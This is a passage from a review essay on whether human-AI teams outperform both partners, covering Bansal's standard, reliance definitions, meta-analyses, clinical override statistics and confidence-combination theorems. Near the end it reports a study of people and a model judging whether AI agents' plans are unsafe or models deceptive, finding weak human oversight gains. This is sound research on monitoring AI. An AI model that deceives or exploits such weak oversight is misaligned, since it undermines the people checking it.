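Ferrario and colleagues treat this as a special case and note that it would disappear under a looser rule requiring the team only to match the better partner. But the difficulty starts well before an AI is perfect. An AI that errs once in 1,000 cases leaves a person one chance to help and 999 chances to do harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related limit from a model in which people sometimes misuse advice. In that model, a team can beat both partners only while the AI is strong enough to help the person but not yet strong enough to replace them. This range of AI strength narrows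 as the person's information and the AI's overlap more.

Whether this counts against the standard depends on what the standard is for. When a team with a perfect AI fails, the result correctly shows that the person adds no accuracy, which is what Bansal's rational developer wanted to know. It doesn't mean that the team's decisions are unreliable.

Ferrario and colleagues ask when, for example, a patient has good reason to accept a decision that a doctor made with an AI. They answer that the process behind the decision must be reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results. Evidence of reliability includes past complementary performance, whether the process meets the scientific standards of its field, and whether an institution trains users, monitors errors and controls updates. Complementary performance is neither necessary for reliability, as the perfect AI shows, nor sufficient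 for it, as the 40% team shows.

One of their examples is a forensic examiner who compares recorded voices with the help of a reliable tool. The two usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly, while every extra check takes up scarce time and has to withstand cross-examination in court. The laboratory welcomes a gain that takes little extra work but doesn't pursue one. Ferrario and colleagues likewise advise regulators not to require complementary performance, because organisations would then focus on passing that test and neglect the rest of the process. They offer a checklist instead, which covers far more than the standard but leaves people to judge how far strong evidence of one kind should make up for weak evidence of another.

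### Good decisions and lucky ones

Many researchers aim for appropriate reliance instead of complementary performance, and usually define it as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor goal. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications and the bank approves both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded definition, the bank was right to follow the advice for the first borrower and wrong to follow it for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

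Some researchers prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when a person should expect it to do better than they would. If a person is usually right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure, and doing so is still the right choice in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

A good strategy still may not produce complementary performance. Someone who knows only the partners' past accuracy should always follow the more accurate one, and so can never outperform that partner. To do better, a person needs to know something about the specific case. For example, experienced photographers leave the camera's exposure on automatic most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. People who misjudge their own accuracy may also follow the AI in the wrong cases.

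Outcome-graded reliance also differs from team performance. Avery, the person in Fok and Weld's example of perfect checking, sorts images into 1,000 categories and goes from 80% accuracy alone to 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Blake has the same AI and checks its answers just as well, but is right only 50% of the time alone, so the team reaches only

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$$

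Both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the outcome-graded definition, yet their results are 27 points apart. Fok and Weld conclude that overall performance is the better objective and call complementary performance "the holy grail". Their example also supports Ferrario and colleagues' point about absolute accuracy, because Blake's team passes even though it gets 45% of its cases wrong.

### What the available information would allow

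Jessica Hullman's group at Northwestern University asks how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the information a team has. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none otherwise. If the chance of rain is 40%, a person who carries the umbrella loses 30 points on average, and one who leaves it loses 40. Carrying it is therefore the right decision, even though six such days in ten stay dry and a score based on accuracy would count the choice as a mistake.

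The group's 2024 paper applied this approach to advice from an AI. Guo and colleagues placed each team on a scale. The bottom is the better partner's score, which is the bar Bansal set, and the top is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both partners' answers and chooses between them. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the top was barely above the bottom, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. This supports Bansal's complaint that such studies gave teams almost no chance of beating the better partner.

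On the 2021 LSAT questions, the teams passed Bansal's test but covered only a small part of the scale. People followed the AI somewhat too often, which lowered their scores a little, but following it on the wrong questions lowered them far more. Two people who accept the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements can score very differently, depending on which answers they accept. Guo and colleagues' main estimate of the ideal score is an upper limit, so it may exaggerate how far the teams fell short, though they report the same conclusions from a more cautious estimate.

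Their diagnosis suggests that explanations should help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, rather than raise or lower their overall trust in it. Bansal now says something similar on his website, summarising the 2021 result as showing that explanations improve decisions only when people have enough expertise to disagree with the model. However, the experiment did not vary participants' expertise.

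The 2025 paper measures what one partner could add to the other. If *D* stands for the decisions already available, *V* for some further information and *R* for the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with a given set of information, the value of *V* is

$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

Bansal's test gives the same verdict in two different situations. Measuring how much useful information the person's judgements add to the AI's predictions would distinguish them. If the judgements add nothing, no redesign of the advice will change that. If they add a lot and the team still fails, the team didn't use what the person had to contribute.

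In the group's own experiment, people gained more from working with the AI when it had more information that their judgements lacked. They also gained more when an explanation highlighted that information. These gains are augmentation, meaning improvement over people working alone, so they don't establish that the teams beat the AI. Like Bansal's standard, the method requires known outcomes. Its ideal decision-maker also understands exactly how each piece of information relates to the outcome, which real people seldom do.

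All these critics still compare the team with the AI working alone, as Bansal does. Hullman's group uses this comparison as the bottom of a scale, and Ferrario and colleagues want designers to report the result along with the size, stability and cost of any gain. The clearest disagreement with Bansal is over fairness and accountability. Bansal and his co-authors treated law and accountability as reasons to keep a person involved even when the team fails the test. Ferrario and colleagues want these concerns to count in judging the team itself, including a team that passes.

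## How often teams beat both partners, and what it takes

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large meta-analysis of human-AI teams. A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on a common scale and averages them, with more weight on the more precise ones. The paper included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers in the first search, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations.

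On average, teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the two partners (g = -0.23, 95% interval from -0.39 to -0.07), so they did not achieve complementary performance.

Vaccaro and her colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in the second comparison to real differences between experiments rather than chance, so many teams must have done far better or worse than the average of -0.23. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when they chose from a fixed set of options (-0.27) and seemed to do better when they created something, such as text or an image (0.19). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's press release, emphasized the creative tasks. But only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks, and the gain was not significantly different from zero.

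### Who is stronger alone

The partners' relative strength mattered most in the 2024 analysis. Teams beat both partners when the person was more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when it was the more accurate partner (g = -0.54).

In one of the experiments, researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

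| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people more with the reviews (14 points) than with the birds (9 points), yet only the bird team achieved complementary performance. This is partly because, when the person is the stronger partner, a team that outperforms the person also outperforms the AI, whereas a team that improves on the person may still fall short of an AI that is well ahead.

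Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason: people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Results from the two tasks give this some support. If the partners' errors were independent, someone who always picked the right answer when either partner had it would have scored about 88% on reviews and 95% on birds, 14 or 15 points above the better partner in each case. Both teams therefore had similar room to improve, but only the bird team beat its better partner, achieving most of the possible gain.

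Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the teams' performance. On Fok and Weld's view, explanations should make little difference on average because people can check only a minority of them.

### The 2026 update

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were classifiers that predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The results of their run of 26 October 2026 look much like the old ones:

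| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older systems | Generative AI only |
| Team against person alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Team against better partner | -0.23 (370 effect sizes) | -0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The update in the bottom row covers 420 papers, but fewer than 9% of its effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI working alone. Most research on people working with generative AI therefore cannot test Bansal's standard, five years after he and his co-authors complained that this comparison was missing.

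A trial with doctors shows why a team should also be compared with the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but comparing only the two groups of doctors would suggest that it had little to offer.

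The 2024 finding that teams did best when the person was the stronger partner seems less dependable in the new data. Teams using generative AI beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, a team that beats the person has beaten both partners, so the weaker result bears directly on how often teams do that.

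Explanations look more helpful than before, as experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = .002). This may be because a language model's explanations more often add new information, as the Wikipedia evidence did. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task also did better relative to both the person alone (p = .005) and the better partner alone (p = .031). In 2024, Vaccaro and her colleagues had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

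These comparisons are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and they tested each feature separately, so a feature's apparent effect may come from something else about the experiments that used it. Results again vary very widely between experiments. If eight outliers are left out of the 54 experiments that measured the AI alone, the shortfall shrinks from -0.35 to -0.20 but remains significant. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

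Using AI to read the papers adds uncertainty. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from another company checked a further 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. This suggests the extracted numbers are reliable, though different models can make the same mistakes.

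### What has to happen when the partners disagree

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out what a team must do to beat both partners. They consider questions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision.

Suppose the team never departs from an answer that both partners gave. It can then differ from either partner only when they disagree, and in a disagreement exactly one of them is right. If the final decision sticks with the person, call it an override of the AI. Each correct override puts the team one decision ahead of the AI, and each mistaken one puts it one behind. If the person gives way to the AI, call it a switch, which moves the team ahead of or behind the person in the same manner. So, counting correct decisions,

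$$\text{team} - \text{AI} = \text{right overrides} - \text{wrong overrides}$$

$$\text{team} - \text{person} = \text{right switches} - \text{wrong switches}$$

A team achieves complementary performance when it outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. If the AI is the stronger partner, this depends only on the person's overrides of the AI, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

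Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a first answer before seeing the AI's:

| Study | Person | AI | Team | Overrides, right / wrong | Switches, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
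| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Only the last three of the seven teams beat both partners. The radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so they made 36 fewer correct decisions than it did. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions overrode theirs correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. In every study, switches were right more often than wrong, so every team improved on the doctors alone. The AI was the stronger partner in all four studies where the team fell short.

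In practice, doctors sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. The knee radiologists did so 12 times and were wrong in 11, a net loss of another 10 correct decisions. In the X-ray study, doctors made 10 such changes correctly and 16 wrongly, a net loss of six, but they gained far more from overrides and switches. Campagner and colleagues' general condition accounts for these losses by requiring that the gain from overrides and the gain from switches each exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

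The condition is a matter of arithmetic, and applying it requires knowing the right answers, but it does show where a team fails. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest something closer to the opposite. When knee radiologists disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer, even if it was wrong. They held firm in 202 of 223 cases (91%) where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 238 of 284 cases (84%) where they were wrong and the AI was right.

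The other failures look similar. In all four, when the AI disagreed, doctors kept at least 85% of their right answers and between 59% and 84% of their wrong ones. The colorectal endoscopists kept fewer of their right answers (64%), but also far fewer of their wrong ones (23%). In the X-ray study, the figures were 90% and 19%. Margondai and colleagues report a similar finding from a separate radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not raise average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight.

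Seven studies are a small sample, and five of them used a simulated AI. Only one of the five teams with a simulated AI passed, while both teams with a real AI did. The X-ray team's nine-point gain over the doctors comes from 12 images. The table contains 288 decisions on those images. The study's seven orthopaedists would have made only 84 if they had judged each image once, so they presumably judged the images repeatedly.

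### Why confidence does not settle it

A team can't use the partners' overall accuracy to decide which of them to believe in a given case. It can instead compare how confident each partner is, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this isn't guaranteed to work either.

Peng and colleagues assume that both partners give calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, disease is present in 80% of the cases to which a partner assigns an 80% chance of it. They show that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the weaker partner in some situation, unless the rule in effect always follows the same partner.

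An invented example with 100 patients shows how this can happen:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate of illness | AI's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 15 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 50 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 40 of them are. She gives another 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of them are ill. The AI's figures are the same. Each alone makes the right call for 75 patients, but a team that follows the more confident partner gets only 65 right. When the two disagree, the team follows whoever says 80%, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is, and in this example that partner is wrong every time. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

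A team that had studied its past cases could learn the rule of diagnosing illness only when both partners did, and would then get 85 right. Without such study, the team does not know how the partners' judgements relate to each other and to the outcomes. Bansal's production-line game tested this kind of knowledge in 2019. Peng and colleagues allow one exception, because a calibrated partner who is completely certain is always safe to follow. One partner can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

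The theorem shows that any such rule can fail, but not that it usually will. Whether a pair can gain anything depends partly on how often the partners make the same mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026; a different Guo and Wu from those in Hullman's group) argue that once the correlation between two partners' errors passes a threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat both. They tested the claim on people and AI models classifying images. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

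The pattern is plausible, but the mathematics is hard to trust. The formula for the best possible team gives 75% accuracy to two partners who guess independently at random, though no way of combining their guesses could exceed 50%. Guo and colleagues also write that more accurate partners need errors that are less correlated to succeed, but their approximation for the threshold implies the reverse. The general point about shared mistakes doesn't depend on either formula.

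### Knowing something the AI does not

In the classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, human-AI teams outscored both partners on average. The 69 participants ordered stock for three fashion products and were scored on profit, as a share of what someone with perfect foresight and no leftover stock would have earned. Participants with a standard ordering formula and a language model's advice averaged 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two partners for each product.

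Some orders in the game never arrived. The formula kept counting them as stock in transit, and the model did not always detect this. Participants often did, and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer. In another version, the model placed the orders and participants could only give it general guidance every four rounds. The average in that version was 0.464, no better than participants achieved with the formula alone.

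An average like this can mislead. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group could beat both averages even if no player beat both the model and their own unaided play. The researchers estimate that at least 60% of players truly benefited on one product and at least 30% and 36% on the others. But each group had only about 20 people, and with so few, the method tends to give a positive figure even when nobody benefits, so the two lower estimates are weak evidence. The "person alone" also had the formula's help, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to an existing tool.

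A team can also beat both partners when the AI is the stronger one, if the AI's confidence scores identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The model was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could see the evidence the model had found but not its verdict.

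The AI decided most cases alone, so this is more a division of labour than a team in the sense used so far. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which inflates the result a little, though a range of cut-offs worked. As people became better at checking facts, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to extend the approach and mostly failed. They gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, partners and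 confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better partner.

The confidence scores probably explain the difference from Jain's study. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's agreement with one another was a weaker signal, at 0.64.

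The human contribution was less useful when people saw the AI's suggestions. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, were right 20.6% of the time. The groups that saw suggestions did better where Sonnet was right, so their overall accuracy was almost the same as that of unaided groups, but they missed many of the corrections a team needs to beat the AI. The comparison was not controlled, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

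Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them any advice. The seven clinical studies did this, and the doctors kept most of their right answers, but in five of the studies they also kept most of their wrong ones.
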